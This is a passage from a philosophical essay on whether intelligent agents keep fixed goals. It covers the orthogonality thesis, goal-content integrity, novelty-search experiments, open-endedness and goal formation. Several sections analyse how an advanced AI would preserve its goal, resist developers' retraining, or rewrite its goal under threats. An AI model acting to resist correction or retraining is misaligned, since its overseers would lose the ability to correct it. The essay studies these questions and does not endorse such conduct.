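AIXI cannot exist in the physical world, so Armstrong asked what else someone would have to believe to deny his thesis. They would have to believe that, for some goal, a human society would fail to build an efficient machine with that goal, even with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to succeed. They would also have to believe that no evolutionary pressure or training could produce such a machine. He found these claims extraordinarily strong, and they do seem implausible for a goal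 like computing digits of pi. He was less persuasive when he treated the society itself as the agent and asked whether it could achieve the goal if it were motivated enough. People might work hard at counting sand because someone had threatened them, and then counting would be only an instrumental goal.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. It defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms people at mental work in "virtually all domains of interest", which is closer to Good's definition than to the one Bostrom had used two years earlier. The 2014 definition is based on how many things a machine does better than people, and it leaves open whether deciding what to want is one of them. For this reason, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the risk argument uses two meanings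 of intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to something like the 2012 definition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. Two excellent drivers will tend to agree about which roads will be busy at five o'clock, but one may be going to the airport and the other to the beach. Under this definition too, however intelligent an agent is, its intelligence does not determine its goal.

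### Why an agent would keep its goal

Even if a machine could start with any goal, it might later reject that goal. The usual reply is that an agent has to judge a change of goal by its present goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that maximises paperclips and considers preserving ecosystems instead. Suppose it expects a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches, because after switching it would spend its time restoring wetlands. It keeps its goal because it judges both options by how many paperclips they would produce.

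More formally, if U is the machine's present utility function, it switches only when

E[U | switch] > E[U | keep]

where E means the expected value. Here the left side is a thousand and the right side is a billion. The utility function it would have after switching does not appear anywhere. Saving every wetland on Earth would make no difference to the comparison, except through its effect on the number of paperclips. A more intelligent machine would estimate both numbers more accurately, but it would still be estimating paperclips.

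Bostrom called this *goal-content integrity*. It applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its subgoals when it learns something relevant. He thought that for software it was in a sense more basic than self-preservation, because a program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect one copy as long as another pursues the same goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This answer is consistent, but it protects the claim by redescribing any counterexample. One could redescribe the tennis player who became a father in the same way. Häggström explains what a true paperclip maximiser would do, but leaves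 open whether a machine trained to make paperclips is one.

The mechanism therefore assumes that the agent already has a definite goal. Omohundro thought that self-improving machines would come to have one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and petrol. A machine that could rewrite itself would want to remove such flaws and state its goal clearly, so that later versions did not get it wrong. But Bostrom noted that an agent with inconsistent beliefs may lose little by keeping them if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker. Something similar could be true of preferences, in which case a machine's goal might stay vague for a long time.

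To preserve its goal, the agent also has to foresee the change. People often don't, and Bostrom suggested that we let our values drift partly because we do not know exactly what they are. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro applied his reasoning to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria. That is too broad for goal preservation, at least, because a bacterium cannot compare a future in which it keeps its goal with one in which it doesn't.

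Finally, the agent must be able to prevent the change. A developer can retrain a machine without its agreement, and a machine that would rather keep its goal may have no way to do so. Omohundro expected a sufficiently powerful machine to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. This is plausible for machines at the end of an intelligence explosion, but has little bearing on weaker ones that people are still modifying. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that Bostrom's own defence of orthogonality appeals to the possibility of stable, overwhelming final goals. An agent with such goals would keep them, but someone has to show how a machine would acquire them.

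### When changing the goal serves the goal

The formula also allows an agent to give up its goal if doing so would better achieve that goal. Omohundro mentioned an agent whose goal refers to its own utility function, and one for which storing the whole function takes too many resources. Bostrom added an agent that wants to become compassionate. The most interesting cases involve other agents, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) works through many of them.

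They ask why a machine that would produce more paperclips by behaving like an agent with a different goal doesn't just behave that way and keep its own goal. They answer that others may respond to the goal itself. A machine will usually have reason to change its goal only if it cares how others treat it and they can see, at least partly, what its goal is.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 500 paperclips alone or 1,000 with Alice's help, and promises her 100 of them if she helps. Once she has helped, giving her the 100 would leave it with fewer, so it won't. Alice realises this and refuses. If the machine visibly rewrites its goal so that it also cares about keeping promises, she helps, and it ends up with 900 paperclips, which is better by its original standard than the 500 it could make alone.

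Threats work in the same way. A machine that really wants revenge is dangerous to attack, even if revenge would take a lot of its resources. In a negotiation over how to split $100, a machine that would hate to get less than $80 will probably get $80, although two such machines negotiating with each other would get nothing. Miller and colleagues also describe a paperclip maximiser that expects enemies and publicly makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make huge numbers of green paperclips to torment it, which achieves its original goal of having more paperclips.

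In Häggström's own example, a more powerful machine that can read the paperclip maximiser's goal orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation instead. The stronger machine threatens to destroy it and every paperclip it finds if it refuses, and promises to build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström adds that this might fail with a machine that follows functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice developed partly in the hope of making agents immune to such blackmail.

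A series of goal changes can also go badly wrong. In another case from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that values both products equally. A powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximiser approved each change by the goal it had at the time, yet it ends up hating paperclips. It could have avoided this by joining the alliance only if it also made itself strongly averse to any later change that its original goal would reject.

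None of these goals is strictly fixed, because the machine's own reasoning changes them. But the machine never decides that paperclips are not worth making. It revises its goal for the same reason it might buy a better factory. Someone who thinks intelligence includes asking whether one's goals are worthwhile will not find that ability in these examples.

Miller and colleagues say that the exceptions do little to weaken the risk argument. They distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, that more or less any intelligence and goal can go together in any environment, from a weak one, that more or less any such pair can go together in at least one environment. Their examples count against the strong thesis, because whether a machine changes its goal depends partly on how intelligent it is and whom it has to deal with. In a fiercely competitive world, machines might even converge on nearly the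 same goal. But the risk argument is mainly about a machine that quickly becomes far more powerful than everyone else, and such a machine would have little need to win anyone's trust.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The thesis could be true whether only one in a million of the machines that people might build would have a harmful goal or nearly all of them would.

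Bostrom also suggested that a machine that cares only about digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This engineering claim needs evidence about how developers give machines their goals. Armstrong noted that a specific team would build the first AIs with specific methods, and would probably be aiming at a narrow range of goals. He thought the thesis was useful to such a team mainly as a warning that making a machine more intelligent would not be enough to give it good goals. The team's chance of success depends on its methods, which the thesis does not cover.

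## 2011 onward: experiments on whether fixed objectives limit discovery

Some experiments seem to count against the risk argument's assumption that a machine can become extremely capable while keeping one fixed goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) found that aiming at a target could cause a computer search to miss it, and that a search that ignored the target could reach it. If this were true of goals in general, an agent that could never put its goal aside would often be bad at achieving it.

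### Deceptive objectives

Lehman and Stanley work on evolutionary computation. A program starts with random candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one with a *fitness function*, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats the process many times. The fitness function usually measures how close a candidate comes to the objective.

Pursuing an objective directly goes wrong when the objective is *deceptive*, meaning that the steps that lead to it at first look like failure. Lehman and Stanley's example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls her fingers outward. To get free, she has to push them further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. Lehman and Stanley call the steps that lead to an objective "stepping stones", and think they are harder to recognise in advance when the objective is more ambitious.

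In these experiments, a problem counts as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. The usual method therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition. It is still an open question how common such problems are and whether another method can solve them.

Their alternative, *novelty search*, replaces the fitness function with a measure of how much a candidate's behaviour differs from earlier behaviour:

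ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the new behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries. The function dist measures how different two behaviours are, so ρ is the average difference between x and those k behaviours. If ρ is high enough, x joins the archive, and later candidates that repeat it score low.

In a simple example, robots explore a corridor that ends at a wall, with the exit just behind it, 12 metres from the start. Three earlier robots finished at 9, 10 and 11 metres. One new robot finishes at 10 metres and another at 3. With k = 2 and squared distances, which Lehman and Stanley use, the robot at 10 metres gets a novelty score of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and the one at 3 metres gets (36 + 49)/2 = 42.5. A fitness function based on distance to the exit would favour the robot at 10 metres, but novelty search favours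 the one at 3 metres, which might be beside a passage around the wall.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested both methods on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the goal's approximate direction. Every version of the experiment used the same evolutionary algorithm and differed only in how it scored the robots. One version rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, another rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished, and a third scored them at random. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

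The medium maze had dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, the search had to pass through places much further from the goal before reaching it. Lehman and Stanley also removed two outer walls from the hard maze so that robots could wander off into empty space.

| Maze | Runs per method | Solved with novelty | Solved with distance to goal | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
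| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average to find a solution, while the objective-driven search needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than rewarding them at random. The algorithm already had a way to keep its population diverse, so lack of variety does not explain this.

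Novelty search did far worse in the unenclosed maze than in the enclosed one. Outside the walls, a robot could reach a new place by wandering off at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about the maze. In the unenclosed maze, novelty search succeeded five times and the objective-driven search twice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Novelty seems to be a useful guide only when there are few ways of doing something new without also learning something useful.

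Lehman and Stanley found a similar advantage with a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the search rewarded distance travelled. Rewarding distance can favour robots that fall a long way forwards. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling, but once it has tried a few, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

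Novelty search also relied on what the researchers knew about the problem. It did not use the goal's location, but Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour by where it finished because they wanted it to reach a particular place. When they instead described behaviour only by distance from the goal, robots that finished equally far away on opposite sides of the maze counted as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Someone also had to check whether each robot had reached the goal, or the search would have continued past the solution.

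Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not tend to improve a solution once it finds one, so they suggest using an objective to refine what it discovers.

### POET's changing obstacle courses

In the maze experiments, the problem stayed the same while the scores changed. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), Wang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues instead had an algorithm invent new problems while it trained agents to solve them. The problems were two-dimensional obstacle courses for a two-legged walker.

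POET pairs each agent with a course and keeps making small changes to the courses. It also sometimes moves agents between courses, so an agent that has learned to step over stumps might turn out to be good at crossing gaps. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, report that agents trained this way eventually solved courses that agents trained directly on those courses could not. They also expect POET to stop producing anything new once its agents can cross every kind of terrain its course generator can describe. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original algorithm still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

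POET's agents still have objectives, since each one trains to cross its current course. The results therefore support changing the objective during training rather than removing it. This is similar to a teacher assigning easier pieces before a difficult sonata, except that POET has no final task chosen in advance.

### Stanley and Lehman's general conclusion

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley draw the much broader conclusion that ambitious objectives tend to lead a search into dead ends and that great discoveries often come from somewhere else. As they put it in 2011, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." They point out that natural evolution has no final objective and that technology, mathematics and art have no single fixed goal. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they apply the idea to people's lives, where they think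 objectives are more reliable for improving a golf swing than for achieving a dream.

The historical evidence that fixed objectives limit discovery is weaker than the evidence from the maze experiments. We remember the discoveries people stumbled on, but not the far larger number of aimless searches that probably found nothing, like the robots that wandered out of the unenclosed maze. Mathematics as a whole can also lack a single goal even if most mathematicians are trying to prove something in particular.

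The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of the general conclusion, because few objectives have been more ambitious. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed, in 1859. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes him saying the problem's "shadows have guided mathematicians for 150 years". The objective had helped mathematicians decide what to work on rather than leading them all into a dead end, and Alpöge and Claude reached it while aiming at it.

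A more modest version of Stanley and Lehman's view survives. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and builds directly on Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics. Mathlib's many contributors built it for many purposes. So Alpöge and Claude may have pursued only one goal and still needed stepping stones made by people with other goals.

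### Novelty is also an objective

Novelty search also has a fixed objective. It searches for new behaviour throughout the run and never switches to another goal. Lehman and Stanley contrast making the solution the objective with runs where "finding novel behavior is the objective". The maze experiments therefore compare two fixed objectives, rather than an agent whose goal is fixed with one that can revise its goal.

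A search method's objective can also differ from its user's goal. Lehman and Stanley's goal throughout was to find robots that could get through the maze. They found them by running a search that ignored this goal and checking whether each robot had reached the end.

The pi machine could do the same. It might set aside a tenth of its computers to study unfamiliar mathematics, and check each discovery to see whether it led to a faster way of computing digits. If U is the number of digits it will eventually compute, it should explore whenever

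E[U | explore] > E[U | keep refining the current method]

Exploring would be an instrumental goal, and the better the machine understood deceptive objectives, the more of it the machine would do.

The machine can estimate the left side of the formula if it has some evidence that exploring widely tends to help in situations like its own. Stanley and Lehman's experiments provide a little of that evidence. The two researchers could object that nobody knows in advance which stepping stones will matter, but the estimate doesn't require that knowledge.

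A more serious difficulty is knowing when to stop. After a century without a useful result, the pi machine might close its mathematics department a year before the breakthrough. An agent that valued novelty for its own sake would have continued the research, but it would also have kept exploring empty floor in the unenclosed maze. Which agent computes more digits depends on the problem.

A fixed goal does limit which of its discoveries the pi machine would care about. If its mathematicians accidentally invented a beautiful new kind of music, it would sell the music to buy computers, or forget it. A person who made the same discovery might give up mathematics and become a composer. The machine would be just as able to discover the music, but would never come to want it for its own sake. That is a limitation only to someone who thinks an intelligent agent should be able to change what it wants,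 and the maze results don't support that view.

### A formal definition of open-endedness

Lehman and Stanley defined open-endedness as the continual production of novelty. Hughes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, think novelty is not enough, because television static also keeps producing new patterns. They call a process *open-ended* if it keeps producing things an observer finds both new and learnable. The *open-ended intelligence* that Weinbaum and Veitas proposed in 2015 is a different idea, about how agents and their goals come to exist.

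Hughes and colleagues imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, which they call artifacts. After seeing the first t artifacts, she predicts a later one, number T. Her error is ℓ(t, T), and E again means the expected value. The system is *novel* if, however many artifacts she has seen, she can always expect a larger error further ahead:

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

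It is *learnable* if seeing more artifacts always helps her predict the ones still to come:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Suppose a cook invents a new dish every week, each based on the last, and a regular customer tries to guess the ingredients in advance. The table shows how many ingredients the customer expects to get wrong.

| Dishes tasted so far | Errors about dish 2 | Errors about dish 3 | Errors about dish 4 |
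|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | | | 1 |

The errors grow along each row because dishes further ahead are harder to guess, so the cooking is novel. They shrink down each column because the customer learns something about the next dish from each one she tastes, so the cooking is also learnable. If both patterns continued forever, the cook would be open-ended for this customer.

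A cook who chose ingredients at random would fail the test for novelty. A customer would eventually learn the odds, and after that no future dish would be harder to guess than any other. If he switched to an unrelated cuisine every week, his cooking would keep surprising her, but it would not be learnable because knowing last week's dish would not help her predict this week's.

Whether a system's output is new and learnable depends on the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a system designs better and better aircraft. A mouse finds the designs new but cannot learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace can understand them but finds nothing new. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and learnable. Under this definition, the observer also decides what counts as an error, and therefore which features are interesting.

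The definition doesn't refer to the system's goals, and one of Hughes and colleagues' main examples, AlphaGo, has a very simple goal. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and it trained by playing against itself to win. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts. People improved by studying its play, but it went on to find strategies that still beat them. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended, although only within Go, so by their definition a system can be open-ended while training for one fixed objective.

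"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" classifies a system called AdA as open-ended only for a limited time. AdA learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variations, but its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that any superhuman AI, meaning one that does a wide range of tasks better than any human can, must be open-ended. People got as far as they have by continually inventing things and building on earlier inventions, so an AI that surpassed them would have to do this too. Hughes and colleagues thought an AI was unlikely to learn this just by training on a fixed collection of human data, however large. They did not rule out a suitable collection, but thought nobody was likely to assemble one efficiently in advance, because people seldom record how they reached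 their discoveries and because new discoveries depend on earlier ones. They therefore expected that AI would have to form hypotheses and test them against evidence, as scientists do.

It seems that a machine far ahead of human science would have to make discoveries nobody had written down, but Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires more than that. A machine that outperformed people at every task and then stopped improving would be superhuman but not open-ended forever. Hughes and colleagues accept that a machine would stop being open-ended for human observers if it advanced so quickly that they could no longer learn anything from its work, and they treat this as a safety problem. But the machine would be no less capable, and its capability matters more to the risk argument than whether people can follow what it does.

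### Agents that set their own training goals

Some researchers build agents that choose what to practise. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates and pursues its own goals and measures its own success. They were inspired by children, who invent their own problems without anyone rewarding them.

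In their framework, a goal consists of a compact description and a function that measures progress towards the goal. For a robot arm, the description might be a point on a table, and the function might measure how close a block is to that point. Engineers supply both parts in ordinary training with many goals, but an autotelic agent has to come up with them itself and decide which goal to work on.

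The arm needs a rule for choosing what to practise. One option is to practise whatever it is improving at fastest. Suppose its success rate rose from 98 to 99 per cent at touching a block and from 20 to 45 per cent at stacking two blocks, but stayed at zero for juggling. It would then practise stacking without an engineer telling it to, though an engineer probably chose the rule.

*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an agent with a built-in probability distribution over goals, from which it draws one at the start of each training episode. Colas and colleagues say that researchers can often make an externally motivated agent autotelic by putting the goal-generating process inside the agent. For example, if a program on an engineer's laptop picks goals for a robot arm, she could copy the program onto the arm's own computer. The arm could then practise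 the same things in the same order as before, but it would now count as setting its own goals.

Later proposals change what agents maximise or seek, but designers still have to choose it. In *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, Ringstrom argues that maximising reward is not enough for open-ended agency. He proposes that agents generate goals by maximising a form of empowerment, roughly how much an agent can influence what happens next. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) describes societies of "goal-free" agents that have no external rewards and act out of curiosity.

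Autotelic agents choose their own training goals. But if the arm stacks blocks only because it learns fastest on that task, stacking looks more like a subgoal than a new final goal.

Autotelic agents can reasonably be said to set their own goals even though someone else chose the rule. Children did not choose to be curious either, and their curiosity presumably comes from evolution. It matters more whether the agent could come to reject the rule, as someone might decide that she has spent enough of her life chasing new experiences. Colas and colleagues' definition does not require this, so an autotelic agent could have a fixed final goal.

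### Whether AI systems can pose worthwhile problems

People had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for over 150 years, so Claude did not have to come up with it. Mathlib even contained its exact wording in Lean, the language in which a computer checked the proof. The proof shows extraordinary ability to reach a goal that someone else has set, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI system could have posed the question.

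The same is true of the best evidence on how well AI chooses experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts, although the margin of error was wide (1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure skill at picking problems worth solving.

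They did make the aim less explicit on four of the problems by withholding the scoring method from the models. The two models tested then had to infer the goal. They built their own tests of progress in almost every run, but their efficiency fell by roughly half. With only four problems, neither model's drop was statistically significant. The experts never tried this version, so it is unclear whether they would have done better.

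Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the submitted solutions for new ideas, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the result does not show that the models can only recombine what people have invented. About 72 per cent of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20 per cent followed existing recipes, and 8 per cent modified a known method. Perhaps problems with a clear score and 40 hours of computing time seldom require new components.

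Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, came closer to testing whether models can pose problems. They let six language models search the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. In one version, they told the model only that it was a researcher in the area. They then compared the proposals with papers that people published in those areas in 2026. The models' ideas matched the human papers only 18 per cent as well as the human papers matched one another. The models' ideas matched much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches and plans.

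Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review some of the proposals without knowing who or what had written them, because a proposal that resembles no human paper could still be brilliant. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that most were weaker ideas and not missed opportunities. Several of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

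A study in political science found nearly the opposite. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders compared the proposals with shortened versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. They preferred GPT-4's research designs to his only 9 per cent of the time, but they judged the designs from almost all of the leading models released in 2026 to be better than his. They still found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

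The models in *IdeaTaste* were better at finding problems than at finding approaches, while the newest models in political science were better at designing studies than at choosing questions. The tests measured different things, which may explain much of the difference. A model can match other researchers' problems by choosing a popular topic, but that would not make its question more valuable than one of Snyder's. The political science test also included much stronger models.

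The human graders in the political science study did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether a question's quality means anything definite in their field, or whether people value some questions partly because a person asked them. Anthropic had more success with a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. It estimates that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time, but it deliberately looked for cases where people agree. If experts cannot agree on which questions are worth asking, it is hard to tell whether a model has failed to find them.

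In all of these studies, the researchers gave the models the aim of proposing good research. Even a model that became much better at this would have posed a worthwhile problem because someone asked it to. The models' poor questions are also not evidence that fixed goals hold them back. Testing that would require comparing two systems with similar abilities, only one of which could revise its final goal.

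## 2015: intelligence as self-organisation that produces its own goals

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, designs AI systems whose goals change while they run. His definition of intelligence dates from 1995, before Legg and Hutter's. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) describes intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources".

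Wang uses "insufficient" to mean that the system has limited speed and memory, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and that those tasks can be about anything. A paramedic works under roughly these conditions, but a pocket calculator has a complete procedure for every sum it accepts and enough time to carry it out. Wang calls what the calculator does computation and contrasts it with intelligence.

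He uses "adapt" to mean trying to adjust in the light of experience, whether or not the attempt works. A shopkeeper who orders more umbrellas after three wet summers is adapting, even if the fourth summer is dry. Crosby and Shevlin reply in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that success at tasks should count slightly more, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about clever animals and human experts.

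AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, does not seem to be intelligent under this definition. It has unlimited computing power and considers every possibility, so its resources are never insufficient. Legg and Hutter thought that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence was superfluous or wrong. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied. He says that his own system and AIXI address different problems, and he does not call Legg and Hutter's definition wrong.

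### How derived goals come loose

In his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang also defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals with insufficient knowledge and resources. This is close to McCarthy's definition, and it doesn't require an agent to form its own goals. Someone else gives the system its original goals, and Wang says intelligence is morally neutral. The pi machine would qualify, since it has limited resources and has to learn as it goes.

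But Wang doesn't expect a system's goals to stay the same. His own system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), derives new goals from its existing goals and its beliefs. If it has the goal of being warm and a belief that fires give warmth, it will derive the goal of having a fire. It first raises a number that represents how desirable a fire is, taking account of the other goals it has considered, and pursues the fire only if that number is high enough.

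After that, NARS keeps no permanent link between the new goal and the old one. Tracking where every goal came from would take too much time and memory, and a derived goal is often still useful after the original has been achieved or dropped. As a result, NARS may keep pursuing a derived goal that no longer serves the original, or even interferes with it. Wang calls this *goal alienation* and thinks it explains why people play games and make music for fun, whatever those activities were originally for.

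If the pi machine worked like NARS, it would begin by collecting computers to calculate digits. Years later, it might be collecting computers for their own sake and leaving most of them switched off so that they lasted longer. It would have acquired a new final goal without deciding that digits were not worth having.

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls goal alienation "an inevitable process in any truly intelligent system". If he is right, no intelligent agent can keep a fixed goal for long, which would undermine Bostrom's claim that agents will tend to preserve their final goals.

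"Inevitable" seems too strong. The pi machine may not be able to remember the origin of every subgoal, but it can easily remember one final goal, and it could check its biggest projects against that goal every month. It would sometimes get the answer wrong, because it might have false beliefs about what helps, but a mistake about how to reach a goal doesn't change the goal. Wang considers a stricter safeguard, under which a system would derive only goals it could prove consistent with the original ones, and he says such a system would have no intelligence. That may be true, but a monthly check doesn't require proof. His argument gives good reason to expect goals to drift in an agent with limited memory that takes no precautions.

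### What Weinbaum and Veitas think the goal definition leaves out

NARS starts with goals that someone has given it. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, wanted a theory that did not start by assuming goals, or even an agent. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014), they observe that intelligent agents "do not appear ready made". They thought general intelligence should be studied through development, because people take years to become competent. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), they gave the name *open-ended intelligence* to the self-organising process by which agents and their goals come to exist.

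Weinbaum and Veitas argue that Legg and Hutter take too much for granted in their definition, starting with the boundary between agent and environment. In nature, that boundary has to form. For example, a fertilised egg divides into cells, some of which become the embryo while others become part of the placenta. Weinbaum and Veitas think that processes like this may show a kind of intelligence that the definition does not cover.

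The definition also leaves out how goals and values form. An agent that is given a goal already has a problem to solve, but Weinbaum and Veitas argue that general intelligence starts earlier, "in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved".

Finally, they say that it ignores agents whose goals are unsettled and who shape one another. For example, two strangers on a long train journey might find a pack of cards, invent a game, and badly want to win it by the time they arrive. Neither could have had that goal when they got on. Legg and Hutter can answer part of this criticism, because their environments can contain other agents and respond to everything the agent has done. But the agent they score always has the same goal, reward. Their list of environments also leaves out any that contain a second AIXI, because no computer program could describe one.

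### The argument against a universal goal

Weinbaum and Veitas think it is absurd to try to remove the limits of any particular goal by giving an agent a "universal goal" that includes all of them, because whatever the agent did for some of these goals would harm others. For example, it cannot fill a bath and empty it at the same time. They conclude that an agent can act intelligently only after something has given some goals priority over others.

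This is a valid objection to an agent that tries to pursue every goal at once, but Legg and Hutter's measure averages over goals instead of combining them. Suppose the left button earns a point in one environment, the right button earns a point in another, and the agent gets 100 presses in each. An agent that tried to maximise both left and right presses would face a conflict, since each press of one button leaves one fewer for the other. The measure tests the agent in each environment separately. An agent that tries the left button first, then keeps pressing whichever button earns points, scores 100 in one environment and 99 in the other. Its average is 99.5, compared with 50 for an agent that always presses left.

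Part of the argument still holds. An agent that could not see its points would average exactly 50 whatever it did, because *x* left presses would earn *x* points in one environment and 100 − *x* in the other. The first agent did better only because it could learn from the reward which goal applied. So something has to select a goal before an agent can be good at pursuing it. Legg and Hutter leave that to the environment, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas want to explain how it happens when nobody gives the agent points.

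### How agents and goals form

Their explanation begins with the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's idea of *individuation*, the process by which something becomes a distinct individual. Simondon thought of change first and saw an individual as a temporarily stable stage of it, whereas we usually start with individuals and ask how they change.

Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of two people arguing. Their disagreement keeps the conversation going, and when they settle a point, their agreement shapes what they argue about next. Nobody could have deduced the outcome in advance, because it depended on what happened in the argument. A footpath across a meadow forms in much the same way. A few people happen to flatten some grass as they cross, and later walkers prefer the flattened grass and eventually wear it into a path that nobody planned.

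The general model describes a population of interacting elements, such as cells, neurons or people. By chance, some of them affect one another more than they affect the rest. This loose cluster develops a clearer boundary if elements that are already coordinated then interact more often, as when neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. Clusters can become the elements of larger clusters, as cells make up organisms and organisms make up societies. Weinbaum and Veitas see no limit in principle to this process.

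Some clusters reach *operational closure*, which means that every process in the cluster depends on others in it and helps sustain others. In an island village, for example, a farmer might grow grain, a miller grind it, and a baker feed all three of them. If one stops, they all stop. The village can still trade with the mainland, so it is closed only in the sense that it keeps itself going. Weinbaum and Veitas took this idea from the enactive theory of cognition, which treats survival as such a system's basic value, so rain is good for the village if it keeps the grain growing.

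But they don't think survival has to come first, because most individuals have a *fluid identity*. These individuals remain closed systems, but the processes that make them up are gradually replaced. One year the baker starts buying flour from the mainland and the miller opens a guesthouse. Later the farmer turns a field into a campsite. The village changes little from one year to the next, but after fifty years it lives off tourists. It now wants a faster ferry and a dry August, neither of which would have been any use to it at the start.

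This is goal formation, since nobody supplied the new goals. But the pi machine seemed to lack something different, the ability to ask whether its digits were worth having. The village never had to consider whether tourism was a better aim than farming, and it could just as easily have drifted towards a worse one. Weinbaum and Veitas think that natural evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else. Yet evolution gave animals their goals without any assessment of whether those goals were worth pursuing. Even a great deal of open-ended intelligence could therefore produce an agent that is unable to question what it wants.

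### A measure that does not mention goals

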